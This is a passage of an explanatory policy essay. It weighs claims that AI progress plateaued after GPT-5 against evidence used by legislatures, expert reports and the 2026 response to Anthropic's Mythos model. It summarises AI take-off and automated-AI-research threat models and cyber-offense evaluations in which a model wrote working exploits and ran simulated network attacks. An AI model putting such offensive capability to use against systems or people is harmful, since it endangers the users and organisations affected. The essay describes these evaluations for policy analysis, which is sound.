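Others took the release as proof that AI had peaked. The Bloomberg Government column *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* described hype and a plateau. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The columnist thought executives might be committing securities fraud if they promoted AGI to investors while knowing it was far off, which is a reason for more legal scrutiny of AI companies.

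### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

Two days after the release of GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was replying to people who expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced his post in full under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

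Sacks saw the opposite of a take-off. The leading models were getting similar benchmark scores, and developers kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible during a take-off. Models were also specializing, for instance in coding, mathematics or personality, and none was becoming all-knowing.

He described the result as "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold, and gave several reasons to welcome it:

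- Five large American companies were competing at the frontier, which Sacks thought would produce a balance of power and help the United States win the AI race.
- No single company or government controlled AI. Sacks regarded an alliance of corporate and state power, used for censorship, as the likeliest bad outcome.
- Open-source models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost.
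- Startups could build specialized products on top of general models, so one superintelligence would not capture all the value.
- People still had to set goals for the models, supply context and check the results. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

Sacks combined the convergence argument with doubts about AGI, but he did not say that AI had stopped improving. He wrote that quality, usability and value for money were showing "strong improvement" at the top companies. He conceded that the situation "could change" and that the market might end up with a few companies once the investment boom was over. The blog's author, who endorsed the post, was also "quite pleased" with GPT-5.

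Some of his reasons were open to challenge at the time. In *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (2025), Lichtenberg cited a survey by the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July, with nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". This is weak evidence about AI, because the category includes other technology and the figure covers only one month. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* noted that a newcomer can displace established technology companies, as Google did in search. That example supports Sacks's belief in competition, but it also shows that one company can come to dominate a market that had several strong ones.

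### Krishnan, and the mood in Washington

Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, made a stronger claim soon after GPT-5 came out, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". In September he said the administration aimed to get most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying of success in that race, "the metric is market share."

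Neither Sacks's post nor Krishnan's mentions state law. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that both men pushed for preemption in Congress. It also reports that Sacks left the White House early in 2026 and that Krishnan planned to leave that June.

Several people who followed AI policy thought GPT-5 had changed opinion in Washington. One of them, Dave Kasten, wrote that many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Mowshowitz quotes a Financial Times report in which unnamed analysts said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models. Transformer expressed concern that officials like Sacks would develop a "false sense of security". *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, warned that further disappointing releases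 would keep shifting officials' views.

These accounts are anecdotes, mostly from people who feared that officials would neglect AI risk. Mowshowitz, who shared that fear, doubted that GPT-5 had caused the change in policy. The administration had been pursuing market share for months, so in his view the release had only given it a new talking point.

The hearing on 18 September, six weeks after GPT-5's release, gives firmer evidence of what legislators were saying. Supporters of preemption did not cite a slowdown there. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who wanted a national framework, said that AI's capabilities were accelerating "in an exponential way" and pointed to models that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, years before most experts expected. Frazier testified that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons, and concluded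 that only the federal government should regulate the training of frontier models.

*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) asked Congress to preempt state rules for frontier models before other state AI laws. Thierer argued that state officials lacked the necessary expertise and access to classified intelligence. He proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee frontier model safety, and he was open to new federal transparency requirements. His reasons for moving oversight away from the states become stronger if the models are more dangerous.

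### Sceptics who wanted regulation

Gary Marcus, who had warned of a wall since 2022, also thought GPT-5 had discredited predictions of imminent AGI. In a September New York Times article, "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", he wrote that the model showed scaling had "lost steam" and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. But he wanted that rethinking to include more regulation. He complained that AI companies had faced almost none, and called for laws on harms such as deepfakes and cybercrime. In 2023, he had asked the Senate for a new agency to oversee AI.

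Marcus's forecast was also less reassuring than the article's title. He considered AGI by 2027 a remote possibility and AGI by 2029 very unlikely, but estimated it was about 8 to 15 years away. Many people would consider that soon for a technology that could do most human intellectual work.

The AI Now Institute reached a similar position for different reasons. In *The AGI Mythology*, it argued that the promise of imminent AGI was distorting debates about AI by making the industry's present course look inevitable, and it wanted the public to contest that course. At the May hearing, Kak told Congress that "we don't have 10 years to wait" and described systems that had already done harm, including one that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. Her case for state laws did not depend on AI models improving further.

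Ball, who had just left a job in the White House, believed that AI was improving quickly. He thought a federal framework overriding state laws should look nothing like the moratorium, and called it "insane" to expect preemption and protection from lawsuits in return for publishing some safety documents. A person's view of the pace of progress was thus a poor guide to whether they wanted regulation.

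### Does the timing argument hold?

Anyone who cites GPT-5 as a reason for a long delay in regulation has to argue that the release showed a slowdown, that a slowdown means dangerous systems are far off, and that distant dangers justify having no rules now.

If the whole field were slowing down, several developers' best models would stay below the earlier trend for many months. GPT-5 was one release from one company, OpenAI, which had chosen to limit compute. If GPT-5 had been far below METR's trend, that would have been a reason to suspect a slowdown at OpenAI and to look at what Google and Anthropic released next.

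Krishnan's claim was about AGI, so it could be right even if progress had not slowed. A disappointing GPT-5 was some evidence against AGI within a year or two, because AGI that soon would require even faster progress. The amount of evidence is easy to overstate, though. Suppose that someone had previously put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20%, and thought that a disappointing GPT-5 was twice as likely if AGI was further off. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should fall to

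(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11, or about 11%.

A disappointing GPT-5 would lower the estimate to 1% only if that outcome were about 25 times as likely if AGI was further off. That ratio is hard to defend, because OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to release a cheaper model. Krishnan could fairly have said AGI was "less likely," but "effectively proven wrong" was far too strong unless Krishnan meant only the next few months.

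A model can also be dangerous long before it is AGI. Frazier's example of biological weapons requires a system good at one kind of scientific work, and most of the harms Kak described came from systems much simpler than GPT-5.

Counted from 2025, Marcus's estimate of 8 to 15 years puts AGI between 2033 and 2040. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, so even by a prominent sceptic's forecast, AGI might have arrived while states still could not enforce any AI-specific rules. Laws also take time to write and bring into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and under the guidelines, fines for general-purpose models were to start in August 2026, more than five years later. California took about two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to have a frontier law in force. To have rules working by 2033, a government as slow as the EU would have to begin by 2028, and one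 as quick as California by 2031.

The best reply is that early rules soon become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no rules specific to general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them later, and reasoning models exposed a weakness in compute thresholds within about a year of the American executive order. A legislator who expects dangerous systems in the 2030s could sensibly postpone detailed safety standards, but the delay is useful only if legislators learn something in the meantime. The moratorium did not require companies to disclose anything, and it would have blocked state laws that did. It also had no provision for ending early if models became dangerous. A two-year pause with federal reporting duties would have fitted the argument for delay much better.

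### Does the convergence argument hold?

Sacks was right that the leading models were close in ability in August 2025, although benchmarks can exaggerate how close. When several models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores bunch together even if one model is much better at harder work.

He was also right that this counted against forecasts that one developer's model would already have begun to improve itself rapidly, since other companies should not then have been able to keep overtaking it. But most forecasts of a take-off put it later, once AI could do much of the work of AI research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, placed it in 2027. Companies could have been close together in 2025 whether or not that scenario later came true.

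The bunching also doesn't indicate how fast models are improving. Suppose five companies' models have time horizons within 20% of one another, and all five horizons double every seven months. A year later, the horizons are still within 20% of one another, but the models can do tasks more than three times as long. The gap would be the same if all five had stopped improving.

The difference in ability between AI companies can grow even as the lag between them, measured in months, shrinks. If time horizons double every seven months, a company six months behind has a time horizon a little over half the leader's. If they double every four months, the same lag leaves it with about a third.

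The conclusion about policy is weaker still. Competition does make it harder for a company to charge excessive prices or control what people can say, and Sacks's fear of concentrated power is a good reason to avoid rules that only the largest companies can afford. But having five suppliers does not stop a customer from misusing a model, and open-source models with 80% to 90% of the capability make misuse harder to prevent. Competition may also tempt companies to shorten their safety tests to release first. Caputo had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from convergence, that regulators have more companies to watch if many can reach the frontier.

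Sacks's argument is therefore a reply to people who wanted strict rules solely because they expected one company to take over the world. It is a weak argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic harm from any covered developer's model.

### A later date for AGI, and an executive order

Late in 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus welcomed the change. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, and Marcus argued that the country had built its "entire national policy" on an idea without sound analysis behind it.

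The change was better evidence about timing than GPT-5 had been, because someone known for predicting early dates had revised his own forecast. But the forecast moved by only a few years, and 2030 would still have fallen halfway through the moratorium. Marcus's account of national policy is hard to reconcile with what White House advisers had been saying. By then, Sacks had called AGI overhyped, and Krishnan was measuring success by market share.

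Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports on 17 November that House Republican leaders might revive preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill. President Trump backed the idea the next day, crediting AI investment with making the American economy the "hottest" in the world. Vance warned about "progressive" states controlling the future of AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). A supporter of preemption, in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), began from the premise that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that state laws threatened to slow it.

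The Institute for Law & AI thought a new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if Congress combined it with substantive federal rules. Republican leaders did not reach such a deal, and Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order cited a patchwork of 50 different sets of rules and a race with foreign adversaries as reasons for these steps. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, it also directed Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal framework for Congress. Eight days later, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

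## How legislatures and expert bodies weighed the claims, 2025 to early 2026

Several official bodies had to judge the pace of AI progress while others claimed it had plateaued. An international group of experts examined the argument that larger training runs were becoming less effective, along with the results from reasoning models, but recommended no policy. California, New York, Britain and the European Union acted mostly on other grounds, and none concluded that a slowdown had made rules unnecessary.

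### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who later defended SB 1047, chaired it. Two of the best-known doubters about scaling also took part, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of May 2024 found no consensus on how to predict progress, months before anyone reported on Orion.

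The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was completed on 5 December 2024, less than four weeks after The Information's report. It warned that scaling laws might not hold for larger models, because researchers had derived them from observation and sometimes from limited data. It also said that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown, "despite ongoing news reports". That was a fair reading, since the news reports had given no figures for loss or compute.

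The experts also asked whether developers could keep scaling. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach 100 times GPT-4's by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. The experts thought the supply of chips, power and data could probably support this growth. But developers might use up the internet's human-written text by 2030, and limits on moving information between chips might stop training runs from growing at somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute.

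By Kaplan's exponent, using 10,000 times the compute would cut pretraining loss by about 37%. That increase in compute is slightly more than two further jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The experts did not know how much this would improve useful abilities, or whether the returns would justify the expense.

OpenAI announced o3 after the writing had ended, so Bengio added a note. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on real work.

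The group said legislators faced an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if abilities improved suddenly. The group noted that some companies and governments were developing frameworks that require specific precautions only when new evidence of a risk appears.

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, the group published an update because it thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) credited the past year's gains mainly to reasoning training and inference compute rather than to larger models. It still described pretraining as important, and noted that the four models with the most training compute to date all came out in 2025.

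The update also reported that the best 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. But Bengio and colleagues also cited evidence that test scores overstated what models could do. Rewording benchmark questions could lower reasoning models' scores by up to 65%. Without outside tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on a programming test designed to exclude questions models had seen in training.

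The update supported the plateau claim that larger pretraining runs were no longer the main source of improvement, but contradicted the broader claim that AI had stopped improving.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. It includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy.

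| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which leveled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Longer computer tasks, as a useful assistant that still struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
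| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with high-level human direction | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive work at or above human level | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The writers considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. Their main reason for expecting a slowdown was money. The computing for a leading training run already cost about $500 million, and the next generation might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappointed investors, companies might sharply cut spending, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

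The main reason to expect acceleration was that AI might speed up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

The edition's compute projections are less precise than they look. The summary gives 125-fold growth by 2030, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold. Both figures fit growth of about fivefold a year, but the first covers three years and the second five. Kaplan's exponent implies that the smaller increase would cut loss by about 21% and the larger by about 33%.

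The scenarios imply different task lengths by 2030. The edition put the 80% time horizon for software tasks at about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months. If that pace continued from the start of 2026, the horizon would reach about 58 hours, more than a working week, by the start of 2030. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would reach only about five and a half hours.

Even in the stall scenario, AI keeps the abilities it already has, so any harm existing models can do remains possible. According to the edition, the largest training runs had probably already exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. In 2024, Hooker could still object that no model in use met that threshold. If progress had stopped completely in early 2026, those laws would still have had existing models to cover.

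The writers thought policymakers could go wrong either by underestimating new capabilities or by overreacting to technical advances with little practical use. They called planning for several scenarios "essential".

### California's expert report

Governor Newsom asked for advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. He chose three people to lead the work, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, had told Booth that a plateau could come just before extremely rapid gains. The group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June.

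*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adopted the international group's view that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that some evidence supported each possibility. Its section on changes since the veto says that capabilities had improved rapidly, largely through inference compute, and gives o1, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The section does not discuss the disappointing pretraining runs.

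Bommasani and colleagues paid closer attention to signs of danger. In February 2025, OpenAI had reported medium levels of risk for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In biology, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Companies produced much of this evidence themselves, which is a weakness, but legislators can learn more about possible harm from it than from pretraining loss.

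The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, without supporting or opposing any bill. It accepted much of the argument against using training compute to decide which models to regulate, and said compute should not be used alone, though it could work as a simple first filter. It advised lawmakers choosing a threshold to consider when a developer can know that it applies, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify the result.

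### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after the release of GPT-5. His office said the law built on the expert report's recommendations, and the two have a lot in common. SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it protects whistleblowers. California's Department of Technology must review the threshold each year, using criteria that closely match the three that Bommasani and colleagues proposed.

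SB 53 does not follow all of the expert report's advice. It does not require developers to submit to outside evaluation, and it puts its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small companies can build influential models, and it gave DeepSeek as an example. It did accept that a revenue test might suit a law meant to protect startups. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model has fewer duties than a large company with a similar one.

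Wiener's 2025 bill was much milder than his 2024 bill, SB 1047, which in its final form required developers to hire an outside auditor and take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. He moved toward disclosure because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The veto came six weeks before the first report about Orion, so the plateau claims cannot explain the change.

Claims of a plateau also gave legislators little reason to reject the milder bill, SB 53. Someone who thought dangerous systems were far off could reasonably object to paying for audits and delaying releases, but would find it harder to object to large companies publishing their safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Newsom had already rejected waiting for a catastrophe, and the legislature's findings leave room for later laws, so legislators could vote for the bill without a firm belief about the pace of progress.

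New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before GPT-5 appeared. The bill's biggest changes came after that vote, when Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that made it milder before signing it in December. She said the law built on California's framework and gave leading technology states a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. Her explanation addressed the complaint about conflicting state laws and did not depend on how fast AI was improving.

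One of the amendments weakened the law by ending the bill's coverage of smaller distilled models, a change that the evidence on AI progress did not support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the month before the amendments became law, notes that researchers had used distillation to make highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. It also warns that the technique can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from closed models. A common standard makes compliance easier, but New York gave up a provision that partly addressed capable models below the compute threshold.

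### The June 2025 hearing in Congress

At a June 2025 House hearing on AI competition with China, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that he believed AI far beyond existing systems might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. The discussion that followed focused more on what such systems might do than on how to measure progress toward them.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon carry out their own research and development. Another witness, Mark Beall, called automated AI research the "red line" that the United States could not let China cross. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Such a law would impose little burden if AGI never arrived, but it would not cover dangerous systems that fall short of AGI,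 and nobody yet knew how to verify that an AGI followed human values.

Clark expected very rapid progress, but when asked whether the government should require outside checks, he said it was too early because experts first had to design the tests and agree on them. He hoped to have standard tests for national security risks within a year, before the systems he was predicting arrived. This is a mild form of the measurement argument, and a good reason not to write detailed pass marks into law before the tests exist. But Congress could still have required companies to give evaluators access, or set a deadline for the tests.

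Asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Clark said Congress should create a federal framework. He warned that blocking state laws without one would leave a regulatory vacuum just as powerful AI was about to arrive. Thomas Mahnken, the third witness, named weak export controls and overregulation as the main mistakes Congress could make. All three witnesses wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, so their disagreement over regulation was not about whether AI had stalled.

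By the September hearing, Representative Kiley was citing AI's results at the International Math Olympiad as evidence that progress was accelerating. Members could check those results, but a mathematics contest provides only indirect evidence of how close AI is to doing its own research, and little evidence about weapons.

### Britain measures progress and keeps its flexible approach

The British government's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and in December 2025 it published its first public analysis of the trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete in half of attempts was doubling about every eight months. The institute described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

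In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience, the average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years' experience.

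The institute also ran biology tests, which covered abilities that METR's software tasks did not measure. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. The 95% interval was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean success for about 54% of the AI group. The study assessed plans, so it does not show how many of these people could have carried one out.

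These results are strong evidence against a general plateau up to the autumn of 2025, because the institute tested abilities that governments worry about and had no model to sell. However, experts only estimated how long the cybersecurity tasks would take a person, whereas METR had timed people on most of its original tasks. The institute also withheld details of its most sensitive tests, so outsiders cannot fully check them. It wrote that the findings "should not be read as a forecast", and its discussion of AI agents does not distinguish gains due to pretraining from those due to later training.

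The institute also estimated that the best open-source models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which partly supports Sacks's picture of a competitive field. For regulators, it also means that an ability first seen in a closed model may be freely available within a year, with safeguards that users can remove.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said the government was preparing for possible rapid effects on society and national security, but the government did not respond with a law like SB 53. It said it would keep testing models and working with developers, while existing regulators would concentrate on how people used AI instead of applying "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Like Thierer, the government treated rapid change as a reason for flexibility. However, regulators who focus on uses may have little power over a company before it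 releases a dangerous model.

### Why the European Commission kept its deadline

On 3 July 2025, shortly before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models were due to begin, the chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies called for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. Their letter, which Pinsent Masons quotes at greater length, also made a reasonable complaint that was unrelated to a plateau: the duties would begin in August, but the code of practice explaining how to comply had not appeared.

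The Commission refused the next day. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In the Commission's recording of the press conference, he cites the Act's legal deadlines as the reason. His answer does not address the pace of AI or the missing guidance.

The timetable was already more lenient than Regnier's words suggested. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Models already on the market had until 2 August 2027, as Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, so the Act already gave them the two years that the chief executives wanted.

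Two weeks after refusing the pause, the European Commission issued guidelines that defended its use of training compute. It accepted part of the targeting argument, calling compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but kept the rule, saying compute was the most suitable measure at present because companies could estimate it fairly easily. It said it might change the approach as technology developed and would keep looking for other criteria, possibly including benchmarks.

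The EU did later delay a different part of the Act. According to Dastra, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those duties concern how organizations use AI, so the delay is not evidence that the EU had come to see regulating frontier models as less urgent.

### Rules that could work under either forecast

Bommasani and colleagues made the clearest case for acting without first settling how fast AI would improve. They wanted policies that would produce better evidence for later decisions. A company would have to report an incident only when one happened, so the burden would stay low if AI stalled and serious incidents were rare. If progress continued, regulators would learn about new dangers earlier. Companies already collected much of the information a disclosure law would require, which would also keep compliance costs down.

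They acknowledged that such a system would cost money. The estimated cost of running a federal program for reporting cyberattacks was billions of dollars over ten years, and people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Reporting also helps only if someone acts on the reports. In the OECD's acceleration scenario, a dangerous ability might spread before legislators could respond to the first warnings.

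A stricter law could address that problem by setting precautions in advance that apply only once a model shows a specified ability. This would suit both slow and fast progress, but it would need reliable tests, which Clark thought did not yet exist. SB 53 partly does this by making large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The final RAISE Act relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. Both laws are therefore easy to justify if progress is slow, but may be too weak if it is fast.

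The table lists the evidence each body used in its reasoning. "No view" means the body's stated reasons did not depend on the pace of progress.

| Body | Date | Evidence for a plateau | Evidence against a plateau | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International expert group (Bengio) | January 2025 | News reports, uncertain scaling laws, limited data | Past scaling, o1 and o3 | Recommended no policy |
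| California's expert group (Bommasani and colleagues) | June 2025 | Disagreement among experts, but not the pretraining reports | Reasoning models, AI agents, companies' risk findings | Recommended disclosure and incident reporting |
| House hearing on China | June 2025 | Not a main topic | Clark's forecast | Took no decision |
| European Commission | July 2025 | No view | No view | Kept the August deadline and the compute threshold |
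| California legislature and governor | September 2025 | No view | No view of their own, but used the expert group's advice | Enacted SB 53 |
| International expert group's update (Bengio and colleagues) | October 2025 | Less reliance on larger models, flawed benchmarks | Reasoning models and time horizons | Recommended no policy |
| New York's governor | December 2025 | No view | No view | Signed the RAISE Act after weakening it |
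| British government, using tests by the UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | None on pretraining | Cybersecurity, software and biology tests | Kept testing models and regulating by use |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Rising costs, possible limits on data and energy | Time horizons, growth in compute | Advised planning for several scenarios |

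## 2026: Mythos and the change of course in Washington

In the spring of 2026, Trump administration officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By the end of June, the administration had asked developers to let it examine their most capable models before release, forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay another. The change began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and decided not to release to the public.

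### What Mythos could do

The model was Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos could, on request, find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for such an attack overnight and had one the next morning. In an experiment with Firefox flaws that later versions of the browser had fixed, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks.

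Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This weakens the timing argument, because a dangerous ability can emerge as a by-product of ordinary commercial progress. But they did not distinguish between gains from pretraining and gains from later training, so their account alone does not show whether larger pretraining runs were still improving models.

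Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it could not publish details of more than 99% of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed them. Outside contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

More independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance.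 The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the later one.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions ongoing discussions with American officials about what the model could do.

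### From an informal request to an executive order

At a House roundtable on 16 April, many members of Congress voiced worries about Mythos. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill people, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

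The White House began by asking Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, as the company had planned. Officials feared that the model might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. Anthropic denied that it lacked the capacity. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk" after it declined to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

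On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that they provide for evaluations before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains that the center had already announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden, and had since renegotiated them. The change was more political than practical. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in 2025, when he removed "safety" from the center's name, that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

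Trump pulled an executive order at the last minute in May, then signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies were to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

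The order relied on a capability test instead of training compute, as critics of compute thresholds had wanted. That made the rule less predictable for developers, who also could not read the classified tests. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's own security benchmarks, so the government would have to keep making harder tests.

The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. Ball still thought it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and called the secrecy of the details "egregious". Dave Kasten, who had described Washington's reaction to GPT-5, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but worried about what companies did before then. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it. Both comments appear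 in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

### The June interventions

In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios described this as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Ball had correctly predicted the direction of policy, although Lutnick used export law instead of the new order.

The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages. Lutnick soon let Mythos return on a limited basis, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes investors and executives who disliked the uncertainty more than the idea of rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build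 when there's a moving target."

### What moved officials

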